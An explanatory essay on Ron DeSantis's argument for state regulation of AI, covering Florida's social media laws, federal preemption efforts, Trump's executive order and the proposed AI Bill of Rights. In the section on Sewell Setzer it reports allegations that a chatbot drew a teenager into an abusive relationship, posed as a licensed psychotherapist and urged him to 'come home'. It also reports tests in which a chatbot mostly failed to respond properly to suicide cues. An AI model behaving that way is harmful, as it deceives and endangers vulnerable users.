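# Ron DeSantis's case for state regulation of AI

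## Background: Florida's social media laws and DeSantis's distrust of Big Tech

Ron DeSantis, a Republican, has been governor of Florida since January 2019. He trained as a lawyer, served in the US Navy's legal corps and sat in the US House of Representatives from 2013 to 2018. He won a second term as governor in 2022, then ran for the Republican presidential nomination and withdrew in January 2024 after losing the first contest to Donald Trump. Florida's constitution bars a third consecutive term, so he could not run again in 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on ‘Real Perils’ of AI, Data Centers* (2026) noted. He leaves office in January 2027.

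Since mid-2025 DeSantis has argued that states must be free to regulate artificial intelligence. This sets him against President Trump, who wants one national approach, and against much of the technology industry. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* (2026) describes Florida as one of the most aggressive states on AI and "Big Tech", DeSantis's usual name for the few largest US technology companies, including the leading AI developers. He was fighting those companies over social media well before he said much about AI, and a good part of his case against them dates from then.

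### Federalism, preemption and the Tenth Amendment

In the United States, both the national (or federal) government and the fifty states make law, and each state has its own legislature, governor and courts. This division of power is called federalism. Congress may legislate only on subjects that the Constitution gives it. One of these is commerce among the states, which courts interpret broadly enough to cover nearly any company that does business nationwide. The Tenth Amendment, ratified in 1791, leaves the remaining powers to the states or the people, which is why most criminal, family and contract law is state law.

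The federal and state governments often have power over the same subject. When their laws conflict, valid federal law overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance where a company could not obey both the state and federal rules.

The Tenth Amendment protects states less than its wording might suggest. Once Congress validly regulates a subject within its powers, a state cannot claim that the amendment reserves that subject to the state. The amendment does prevent Congress from giving orders to state legislatures. For that reason, the Supreme Court in 2018 struck down a federal ban on states authorizing sports betting.

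DeSantis invoked the Tenth Amendment in December 2025, shortly after Trump signed an executive order (a president's written instruction to federal agencies, not a law passed by Congress) telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Orlando Weekly, DeSantis said that the order "doesn't apply against the states directly" and that Florida would win any lawsuit because it would be acting within its Tenth Amendment rights. He was right about the order, which cannot preempt state law by itself, but the Tenth Amendment alone does not support his prediction about the lawsuit. He expected a claim under the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts derive from Congress's power over commerce. It bars states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. Florida would have to show that its law treats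 local and outside companies alike and that the law's benefits justify the burden on interstate trade.

So far, though, the First Amendment has been a bigger obstacle for Florida than preemption. It bars the federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech, but it does not apply to private companies. A platform can therefore delete a user's post without violating the First Amendment, but a state may well violate it by ordering the platform to restore the post.

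### The 2021 law on removing candidates and users

In January 2021, after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, the main social media platforms closed or suspended Trump's accounts. DeSantis signed Florida's Senate Bill 7072 on May 24, 2021, and Gizmodo reports that many observers saw it as a direct response.

The bill barred large platforms from removing Florida political candidates. The fines were $250,000 a day for a candidate for statewide office and $25,000 a day for any other candidate (Florida Governor's Office, 2021). Platforms had to publish their moderation standards and notify users of changes. Users whom a platform treated unfairly could sue for damages, and the state's attorney general could sue under Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. A company that had violated antitrust law could lose the right to contract with public bodies.

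DeSantis defended Florida's social media legislation as a check on private power. At the signing, The Daily Wire reported, he argued that the founders feared concentrated power as a threat to liberty, and that Silicon Valley companies now held more of it than the monopolies that led to US antitrust law. His spokeswoman told Fortune (2021) that Big Tech was "in some ways more powerful than government, and certainly less accountable". According to The Daily Signal, DeSantis had asked whether consumers would choose what information they consume or "oligarchs in Silicon Valley" would choose for them.

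Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sued three days after the signing. According to Fortune, they argued that the law would stop companies from protecting users against pornography, terrorist incitement and foreign propaganda, among other things. Florida's lawyers compared the platforms to public utilities, which a state may require to serve everyone. On June 30, 2021, the trial judge blocked the law with a preliminary injunction, an order that holds while a case proceeds. Law360's *NETCHOICE LLC et al v. UTHMEIER et al* quotes his finding that the law came "nowhere close" to serving a compelling state interest or to being narrowly drawn, which is the test for laws that single out speech by its content.

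The judge also found that federal law probably preempted part of the bill. Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects platforms that remove material in good faith. Supporters of the bill had anticipated this problem. Talgo (2021), an editor at the free-market Heartland Institute, conceded that Section 230 was the law of the land but argued that Florida could still set its own rules, quoting Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 remark that a state may "serve as a laboratory". DeSantis's allies make much the same appeal for state AI laws. It is a good argument for Congress to leave states alone, but it does not answer a preemption claim once Congress has legislated.

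In May 2022 the 11th Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, kept most of the law blocked but let some disclosure rules take effect. The court noted that the law also protected large "journalistic enterprises", a category broad enough to include the pornography site PornHub. YouTube Kids therefore could not have removed PornHub's softcore videos or put an age gate in front of them, according to techyes' *Eleventh circuit blocks florida content moderation ban*.

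The Supreme Court took up the case together with a similar one from Texas and decided both in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. It threw out both appeals court rulings and sent the cases back. The trade groups had asked for the laws to be struck down entirely, and the justices held that no court could do that without first working out everything the laws covered, which might include direct messages or online marketplaces as well as news feeds. Neither side formally won, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a company compiling a feed such as Facebook's is making its own expressive choices, and that a state may not interfere with those choices to correct the ideological balance, which was the main purpose of Florida's law.

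The case is ongoing. The trial court refused to dismiss it in May 2025, and a year later the trade groups were calling the state's latest defense "borderline frivolous", according to Law360's case history. Florida had meanwhile passed another statute, the Digital Bill of Rights, which Self (2023) describes in *Surveilling Big Tech* as a data privacy law with some anti-censorship provisions.

### The 2024 law on children's accounts

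Florida's next major social media law regulated who could have an account, not how platforms moderated content. The legislature's first attempt, House Bill 1, would have banned everyone under 16 from social media, even with a parent's consent. DeSantis, who wanted parents to have a say, vetoed it in March 2024. WUSF (2024) reported that he called the replacement lawmakers were preparing "superior" in his veto letter. That replacement, House Bill 3, bans accounts for children under 14 and allows them for 14- and 15-year-olds if a parent consents.

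Opponents thought little had changed. NetChoice's Carl Szabo compared the bill to a zombie. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, objected that adults would also have to prove their age to use their accounts.

The bill's supporters talked about addiction and avoided politics. Paul Renner, then speaker of the Florida House, called children's social media use "digital trafficking" and predicted, in The Floridian (2024), that NetChoice would sue and lose. The bill's text also focuses on addiction. It applies only to platforms that children use heavily, that run on algorithms, and that have at least one of several listed features, such as endless scrolling or autoplaying videos.

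Renner was right about the lawsuit and, so far, about the result, though Florida lost at first. In June 2025 Judge Mark Walker blocked the law. "Youth are people, not mere people-in-waiting or extensions of their parents," he wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. The state replied that minors could still use platforms without the addictive features. In November 2025 an appeals panel let the law take effect while it considered the case. Branch (2025), writing for the court, called it "a targeted law". The panel voted two to one, and Calvert (2026), in *Restricting Minors’ Access to Social Media*, read the split as a sign of real disagreement among judges about the First Amendment.

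On October 14, 2026, the next panel of three 11th Circuit judges unanimously lifted Walker's injunction. A law that restricts speech based on its content must pass the strict test that the 2021 law failed, but a content-neutral law faces an easier one. *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the panel found that HB 3 probably passes the easier test because it serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Judge Kevin Newsom used Trump's own platform as an example, writing that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected by HB3," as The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026) reported. Newsom had also written the 2022 opinion against SB 7072, which stopped Florida from controlling what platforms publish, while the new ruling allowed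 the state to control how they hook children.

The ruling concerned the injunction, so the case now goes back to the trial court in Tallahassee. NetChoice says it is weighing its options. On the same day, the 11th Circuit sent to state court a separate suit in which Florida accuses Snapchat's owner of breaking the law.

### "Tech overlords": the argument applied to AI

By 2025 DeSantis was applying the argument about private power to AI companies. He said in Jacksonville that year that AI was becoming "a fact of life" and that the state could not ignore it. But he also said, according to Florida Politics, that "we can't just turn the reins over to a bunch of tech overlords".

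DeSantis gave his reasons more fully at a discussion at New College of Florida, a state college in Sarasota. He said that an AI system's answers depend on what goes into it, so "garbage in" produces garbage out. Tampa Bay 28's *DeSantis speaks on importance, dangers of AI at New College roundtable* reports that he described a few companies as "jockeying for control" of the whole world's data. He said they would use that control to pursue an agenda, and that it would be the first time in human history if they did not. FOX 35 Orlando's *Governor DeSantis renews warning of A.I. accessibility* reports that he concluded at the same event that the state had a "responsibility to create a framework" so that the technology benefits Floridians.

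DeSantis's premise about inputs is sound. Developers choose the training data, and they also train a model to prefer some kinds of answer over others, which gives them a more direct way to shape its politics than he mentioned. But he infers their agenda from human nature and offers no measurements of the models' output. The agenda might also just be profit, which is not clearly tied to either party. And AI companies do not all lean the same way. The chatbot he has complained about in most detail is Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk, who is not a progressive. The complaint in Florida Politics was that Grok got the University of Florida's sports championships wrong, which is a factual error and not evidence of bias.

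DeSantis is more specific about bias when he is arguing with other Republicans. Some of them wanted Congress to override, or preempt, state AI laws so that California could not impose "woke" (roughly, left-wing) rules on the whole industry. In December 2025, DeSantis said he shared their dislike of California's politics but that this was no reason to take away Florida's rights. He added that the companies needed no prompting from California because "their muscle memory is to be woke". If he is right about the companies, preemption would leave their bias in place and prevent states from acting against it, which helps explain why he calls it an "amnesty for Big Tech". Even without preemption, it is hard to see what Florida could do about the bias, because a law telling companies to make their chatbots politically balanced would invite the objection that Kagan raised in *Moody*.

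DeSantis's complaint about accountability is stronger. In October 2026 he attacked Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, for saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits (Turner, 2026, *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman*). Altman's point is ordinary in itself, since governments accept some deaths whenever they license cars or medicines. But voters can punish a legislature or regulator for making that trade, and they have no such power over Altman, whose company profits from the product.

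### From political speech to harmful products

Florida carried its methods over to AI along with this argument. The 2021 law let the attorney general use consumer protection law against platforms. In June 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses them of deceptive practices for marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. The concern with children and compulsive use comes from HB 3.

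DeSantis mostly did not extend his free speech argument to AI. In April 2026, he pressed lawmakers to pass his AI Bill of Rights, an ordinary bill despite its name, which includes chatbot rules for minors. He did not talk about censorship. Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026) reports that he cited harm to teenagers and a gunman at Florida State University who had consulted ChatGPT minutes before opening fire. A month earlier, he had said that "there needs to be a way to pull the plug" on machines that cause harm, according to WUSF's *Gov. DeSantis heightens push for AI rules as bill falters* (2026). Uthmeier has since gone further. *Florida Government Weekly Roundup* (2026) describes his proposal to impose criminal penalties on companies whose AI products are involved in crimes, and possibly suspend their business in Florida.

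In 2021 DeSantis objected that tech companies interfered too much with what appeared on their services, and now he objects that they interfere too little. The two positions are compatible, since a political candidate's post is very different from a chatbot's advice to a gunman. But Florida's earlier legal theory, which compared platforms to utilities because they carry other people's messages, is of little use for regulating chatbots, which compose their own.

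### How far the companies' free speech defense reaches

The companies' First Amendment defense has two main parts, and they fare differently when the product is a chatbot.

NetChoice argues that HB 3 makes people hand over sensitive personal data before they can reach lawful speech, that the stored data will attract hackers, and that parents, not the state, should supervise children online. The same objections apply to a law that makes chatbot users prove their age. The October 2026 ruling weakens them considerably in Florida, but a court would not necessarily treat a chatbot law the same way. HB 3 survived because it applies regardless of what is said on a platform. A rule against chatbots producing sexual material for minors or encouraging self-harm would directly regulate what the chatbot says, so a court could apply the stricter test.

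The majority in *Moody* was sympathetic to the other part, the claim that the company itself is speaking. It is unsettled whether this claim covers a chatbot. Kagan's reasoning rested on people at a company deciding what to publish. Nobody at OpenAI decides on a particular answer before ChatGPT gives it, although employees do decide what sort of answers it should tend to give. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered in a separate opinion whether a choice that a company leaves to an AI system is still human expression.

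In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. A mother had sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the company asked the judge to dismiss most of the case on First Amendment grounds. The judge declined, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Her ruling, which does not bind other courts, did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive information, a right that would matter even if a chatbot has no speech of its own.

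Uthmeier's deception claims against OpenAI are less vulnerable to either argument, because the First Amendment does not protect a company that misleads customers about what it sells. Florida would still have to prove that OpenAI misled its customers.

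## The federal attempts to block state AI laws

Any Florida AI law must satisfy the First Amendment, whatever the federal government does. Since 2025, President Trump and his allies in Congress have also tried to keep states from having AI laws at all. They first proposed a moratorium, which would have banned states from making or enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. When Congress would not pass one, Trump pursued some of the same aims by executive order. DeSantis opposed both, but his constitutional objection is narrower than his rhetoric suggests. It applies to what a president can do alone, not to what Congress can do.

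### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a clause on AI. Under the clause, for ten years no state or local government could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted in Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

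DeSantis was among the clause's opponents, and the Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. CalMatters' *Trump's new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard* reports that senators' concerns included the clause's effect on a Tennessee law protecting country musicians and on state laws against child sexual abuse material.

Hung argues that the clause went beyond ordinary preemption because it would have shut states out even if their laws didn't conflict with a federal one. This slightly overstates the clause's reach. Three analysts at the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, point out in Your Observer's *Ron DeSantis is dead wrong about AI* (2025) that the moratorium exempted "generally applicable" laws. Florida could still have sued an AI company for fraud, since a ban on fraud applies to every business, but it could not have enforced a rule written specifically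 for chatbots.

Republicans revived the idea in November 2025, this time hoping to put it in the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). DeSantis responded on X that stripping states of jurisdiction over AI was "a subsidy to Big Tech" and "federal government overreach". The defense bill went ahead without the moratorium. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" and that Republicans would look for another place (Washington Examiner, *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal*).

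DeSantis seems to use "overreach" to mean that Congress has the power to block state AI laws but should not use it. On December 8 he wrote that Congress "could, theoretically, preempt states through legislation", as WUSF's *President Donald Trump eyes AI regulation amid Florida attention* reported. He complained that Congress had offered no "coherent regulatory scheme" and only wanted to stop states from acting. A week later he said that Congress could preempt states "on certain issues" under Article One of the Constitution, which lists Congress's powers, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward* (2025).

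He may have conceded more than he had to. Federal rules for AI companies would fall well within the commerce power, and the Tenth Amendment would not save state laws that Congress validly preempted. But a moratorium without federal rules is harder to defend. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) interprets the Supreme Court's 2018 sports betting decision to mean that Congress cannot bar states from regulating a field unless it also regulates private actors there. The House's clause put no duties on AI companies, so a state could have argued that Congress was just telling legislatures what to do.

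That argument might well have failed. In the same decision, the Court treated as valid a 1978 law that stops states from regulating airline fares and routes, because the law in effect gives airlines a right to operate free of state rules. Congress could give AI developers a similar right. Since 1998, Congress has also barred states from taxing internet access, without imposing a federal tax instead.

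So DeSantis was probably wise to attack the moratorium mainly as policy, where precedent supports him. Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at how Congress had handled earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and found that it typically preempts state law only when it sets a federal rule instead. They add that writing the federal rule helps Congress work out which state powers it needs to preempt.

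### Trump's executive order

On the day DeSantis made his concession about Congress, Trump announced that he would act alone. "There must be only One Rulebook," he wrote, adding that no company could be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something". Florida Phoenix's *'AI Week' crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* called the exchange the most blatant escalation yet in the Republican dispute over AI.

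Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to the part of a federal broadband fund not needed for building connections. The commerce secretary was to publish an evaluation of state laws that might conflict with the administration's goals or the First Amendment, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state AI laws, and his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

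Four days later, DeSantis said that "an executive order can't block the states," according to The Floridian's *DeSantis Moves Forward with AI Protection Plans Despite Executive Order*. An order has legal force only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power to issue it. Rubenstein writes in *Federalism & Algorithms*, a law review article, that federal law can preempt state law but the absence of federal law cannot. Without a new statute, the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

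A state could also challenge the threat to its broadband money by arguing that Congress has not authorized withholding it. In 2018 a federal appeals court held on that ground that Trump could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies.

DeSantis went further and said the order left room for what Florida wanted to do. "They say it doesn't prevent child safety," he said at the same event. This is only partly right. The order exempts state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and a state's own use of AI, but only from the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft. The instructions to the task force contain no such exemption.

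The difference has already mattered in Minnesota. The state banned "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the ban in court. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August 2026, while a federal judge was considering whether to block the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). DeSantis's own proposal includes protections against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). He had doubted that Florida's plans would provoke a federal suit, but the Minnesota case makes that look optimistic.

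He had better grounds for thinking that Florida would win. He expected any suit to rest on the dormant Commerce Clause, which the Supreme Court has narrowed. In 2023 it upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Under that ruling, a chatbot law that treated every company alike would have a good chance, whether Florida or California passed it.

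Colorado faced a more direct attack when xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its 2024 AI Act, which put broad duties on companies whose systems help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. No court ruled on those claims, because Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on May 14, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had expressed reservations about the act well before Trump's order, and the legislature had already delayed it once, so the lawsuits may not have caused the change.

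In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override any conflicting part of a law like Colorado's original act. The FTC's theory is that a state that makes a company alter accurate AI output, for example to reduce bias, forces it to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Courts would not have to defer to the commission anyway, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

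The order also did not stop states from legislating. Six months later, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states were "increasingly" doing what Trump had warned them against, though with narrower bills than before. Levy attributes the narrower bills to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader ones as too hard on the industry.

### The patchwork, California and China

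Trump's side has a serious case for national rules. The Reason analysts, who addressed their case to DeSantis by name, argue that data crosses state borders, so virtually all AI-related economic activity is interstate commerce, which the Constitution's framers put under federal control. Up to 50 states could write widely varying rules, and a large state such as California could end up regulating AI for the whole country. The analysts also think that existing laws cover most of the harms that worry DeSantis, and that new laws rest on guesses about a technology that legislators barely understand.

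The patchwork of state laws is less burdensome than their number suggests. States adopted about 100 AI laws in 2025, according to KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*, and Fu and Phillips-Robins count 107 for 2024. But many of these laws require little of AI companies. In 2024, 22 states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and 16 set up bodies to study AI. When Trump complained of 50 approvals, no state required companies to get approval before releasing an AI model.

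The patchwork argument is stronger for laws about how companies build models. A developer spends enormous sums on one model and sells it everywhere, so conflicting design rules would be expensive. Fu and Phillips-Robins doubt the case for broad preemption but agree that federal rules make the most sense for model design. They note that in 1967 Congress overrode state limits on car emissions and let only California seek a waiver, after carmakers found that they could manage two standards but not more.

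Most of DeSantis's proposals concern how finished products treat Floridians, an area where states have more experience and differences between their laws do less harm. But he has not said much about the problems those differences can cause. He said that a ten-year ban would let a handful of tech companies "drive the train", which is a good reply to a plan for no rules at all but a weaker one to someone who wants a single set of national rules.

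The order's supporters were also worried about Colorado, according to WIOD's *DeSantis Says Florida Can Regulate AI Despite Trump Executive Order* (2025). DeSantis's answer on California, that its politics are no reason to take away Florida's rights, applies equally to Colorado. When he discussed the possibility of those states doing "really crazy things", he said he did not expect anyone to challenge Florida's plans. His answer is fair to Florida's legislature, but it doesn't help a Florida company that has to follow California's rules to sell there.

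Congress has dealt with this problem before. In 2014 Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and about half the states were considering something similar. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a weaker national standard that replaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that an outlier state's rule justifies preemption when it is flawed and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. In September 2025 they found no state AI law that met this test. Colorado's came closest, and the state has since retreated from it. California and New York later passed laws on the largest developers' safety practices, but the two are similar enough that a company can follow both.

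A general moratorium would also have significantly restricted Republican states. After California, the states that enacted the most AI bills in 2025 were Texas, Montana, Utah and Arkansas, according to CalMatters. This is the best support for DeSantis's point about California, that if one state's rule causes trouble, Congress can override that rule and leave the others alone.

His answer on China is weaker. In December 2025 Trump wrote that the United States was beating all countries in AI but "that won't last long" with 50 states involved in the rules. DeSantis's bill would keep Chinese AI tools out of government use, but that is a security measure and doesn't affect who builds the best models. If state laws did threaten the American lead, federalism would be a weak defense of them, because national security is a standard reason for federal control.

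So far they do not seem to have done so. In September 2026, after nine more months of state lawmaking, Trump himself wrote that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot", as Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported. Stricter laws might still have an effect.

### "Amnesty for Big Tech"

By 2026 the argument in Congress had shifted from whether to block state laws to what should replace them. In March the White House published a framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, it would require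 audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

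A week later Politico reported that White House officials and their allies in Congress had met to discuss reviving preemption, possibly by attaching it to an online safety bill. DeSantis answered on X that preempting states without a "sensible federal framework" was "just an amnesty for Big Tech". He added that preemption combined with a "potential de facto bailout of OpenAI" was bad policy and "even worse politics", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026).

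"Amnesty" overstates what even the 2025 moratorium would have done. An amnesty excuses offenses, but the moratorium would have left fraud and consumer protection law in place, so a deception suit like the one Florida has brought against OpenAI could probably have gone ahead. Companies would have escaped duties written specifically for AI, such as rules on how chatbots must treat children. That exemption would be large if older laws fit chatbots badly, as DeSantis believes, but small if existing law is enough, as the Reason analysts argue. The word does not fit the Obernolte-Trahan draft at all, because the draft would have put new duties on the leading developers.

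His other word, "subsidy", is loose but defensible. Preemption gives companies no public money, but it saves them the cost of complying with state rules, while the public bears any harm those rules would have prevented. But small developers would also save money, perhaps more in proportion to their size, and some large developers did not want preemption. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, publicly opposed the moratorium in 2025.

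DeSantis's June post shows that he would accept preemption on one condition, a sensible federal framework. He has not said what would count as sensible, but presumably the framework would have to cover the matters in his own bill, starting with children and chatbots. Federal oversight is not enough by itself, because he criticized Democratic plans for it in September 2026, according to *DeSantis Comments on Suggestion of Democrat AI Oversight* (Jacob B., 2026). The condition is vague enough that he could reject almost any bill without contradicting himself.

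### The "guardrail" post and the 2026 elections

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies, including Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, called for more government oversight. Trump replied on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country already had. *Trump says he's the only 'guardrail' needed for AI data centers* (Turner, 2026) reported that week that DeSantis still wanted controls on AI.

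If Trump's claim were right, neither federal nor state rules would be necessary, so it goes further than arguing for federal rules over state ones. Trump, unlike Altman, was elected. But he cannot run again, and his successor may judge the risks quite differently, whereas a statute would remain in force after both had left office.

DeSantis has political reasons to oppose the federal attempts, as he is a possible presidential candidate for 2028, according to the Washington Examiner. But many other Republicans agree with him. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the moratorium "a terrible provision", and Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said he would have preferred an executive order that did not bar state laws, according to Michigan Public (2025). In June, Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026) reported that even Byron Donalds, the candidate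 Trump backed to succeed DeSantis, disagreed with the president over who should regulate AI.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which makes a moratorium on state AI laws without a federal standard very unlikely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Trump could veto such a standard, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees that threat as a reason for Congress to settle on light regulation.

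The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan. As introduced, it would have barred states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would have left states free to protect minors and to regulate businesses that use AI, so much of what DeSantis wants for Florida could have survived. On November 19 Trahan proposed giving states more room through "floor preemption", under which a state law stands if it protects people more than the federal law does.

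A federal law that set minimum rules would address DeSantis's complaint about amnesty, because companies would face national rules and Florida could still add its own. But California could too, so Republicans who wanted preemption to restrain California would gain very little. Trump has even less reason to sign such a bill, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Until a bill becomes law, state AI laws remain in force unless a court blocks them.

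## The AI Bill of Rights and the protection of children

DeSantis's most concrete arguments for state AI laws are about children. He argues that chatbots can harm minors, that parents often cannot see it happening, and that Florida need not wait for Congress to act. The Florida Senate passed his AI Bill of Rights twice in 2026, almost unanimously, but the House never voted on it.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

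DeSantis most often cites the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide in February 2024. Setzer had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders that year.

Garcia alleged that the chatbot drew her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and that he became increasingly isolated from reality, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). In his last conversation with the chatbot, it urged him to "come home" to it. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in September 2025, published as *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Garcia testified under oath that the chatbot had also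 posed as a licensed psychotherapist and that the platform had no way to alert an adult when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts.

No court ruled on whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with suits by families in other states. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. Setzer had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so causation would have been hard to prove at trial.

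The Senate hearing also supports DeSantis's point about parents. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said she had set screen time limits and parental controls and kept her son off social media, but found his Character.AI conversations only after he had begun to harm himself. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's media nonprofit, told the senators that only 37 percent of parents knew their children were using AI. Nolan reports that a survey by the same group found that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried AI companions.

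Those figures measure use and awareness, not harm. Torney had better evidence of danger from tests his group ran with Stanford Medicine, in which researchers talked to Meta's chatbot through accounts registered to 14-year-olds. Even when the researchers made obvious references to suicide, the chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one conversation in five.

### The December 2025 proposal

Garcia joined DeSantis when he announced his proposal on December 4, 2025, at The Villages, a retirement community in central Florida. She said an adult who behaved as the chatbot had "would be in jail". DeSantis warned of "an age of darkness and deceit" if the state did not handle AI properly, according to Route Fifty's *‘Age of darkness and deceit’*.

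*Governor Ron DeSantis announces proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights*, from the governor's office, describes a plan that would let parents read their children's conversations with a chatbot, set the hours of use and receive alerts about worrying behavior. Companies would have to tell customers when they were dealing with AI, and could not sell data that identified those customers. Government agencies could not use Chinese AI tools.

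Three of his ideas did not make it into SB 482, which Senator Tom Leek filed on December 22. DeSantis had wanted to ban AI from providing "licensed" therapy, to stop insurers from denying claims on the word of an AI system alone, and to make lawyers certify whether they had used AI to write their briefs. (His data center proposals went into a separate bill.)

Dropping the therapy ban is hard to reconcile with the case for the bill, since one of Garcia's complaints was that a chatbot had posed as a therapist. In the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Senate President Ben Albritton said it was "not moral" for a computer to advise someone seeking mental health treatment. The bill he was praising would have allowed this if the user got a notice that the adviser was not human.

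### What SB 482 would have required

The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), the version of the AI Bill of Rights that went to the Senate floor, lists twelve rights, including a parent's right to control a child's use of AI. But it also states that the list creates no "new or independent rights".

The enforceable rules come after the list, and the strictest of them cover companion chatbots. The bill defines these as programs that can meet a user's "social needs" by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. Anyone under 18 would have needed a parent's consent to hold an account. The parent could then:

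- get copies of every conversation;
- limit the hours and days of use;
- block contact with other users;
- receive an alert if the child expressed a wish to harm themselves or someone else.

The platform would also have had to remind the child to take a break and state that the chatbot was not human, both at the start and then every hour. It would have had to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing "material harmful to minors".

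Florida law defines that last phrase narrowly, as sexual material. Apart from the alert to a parent, the bill therefore required nothing to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide. California's chatbot law requires companies to keep a protocol for preventing such content and to refer suicidal users to crisis services, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026). Florida's bill was stronger on parental control, since California's law does not require a parent's consent or give parents transcripts.

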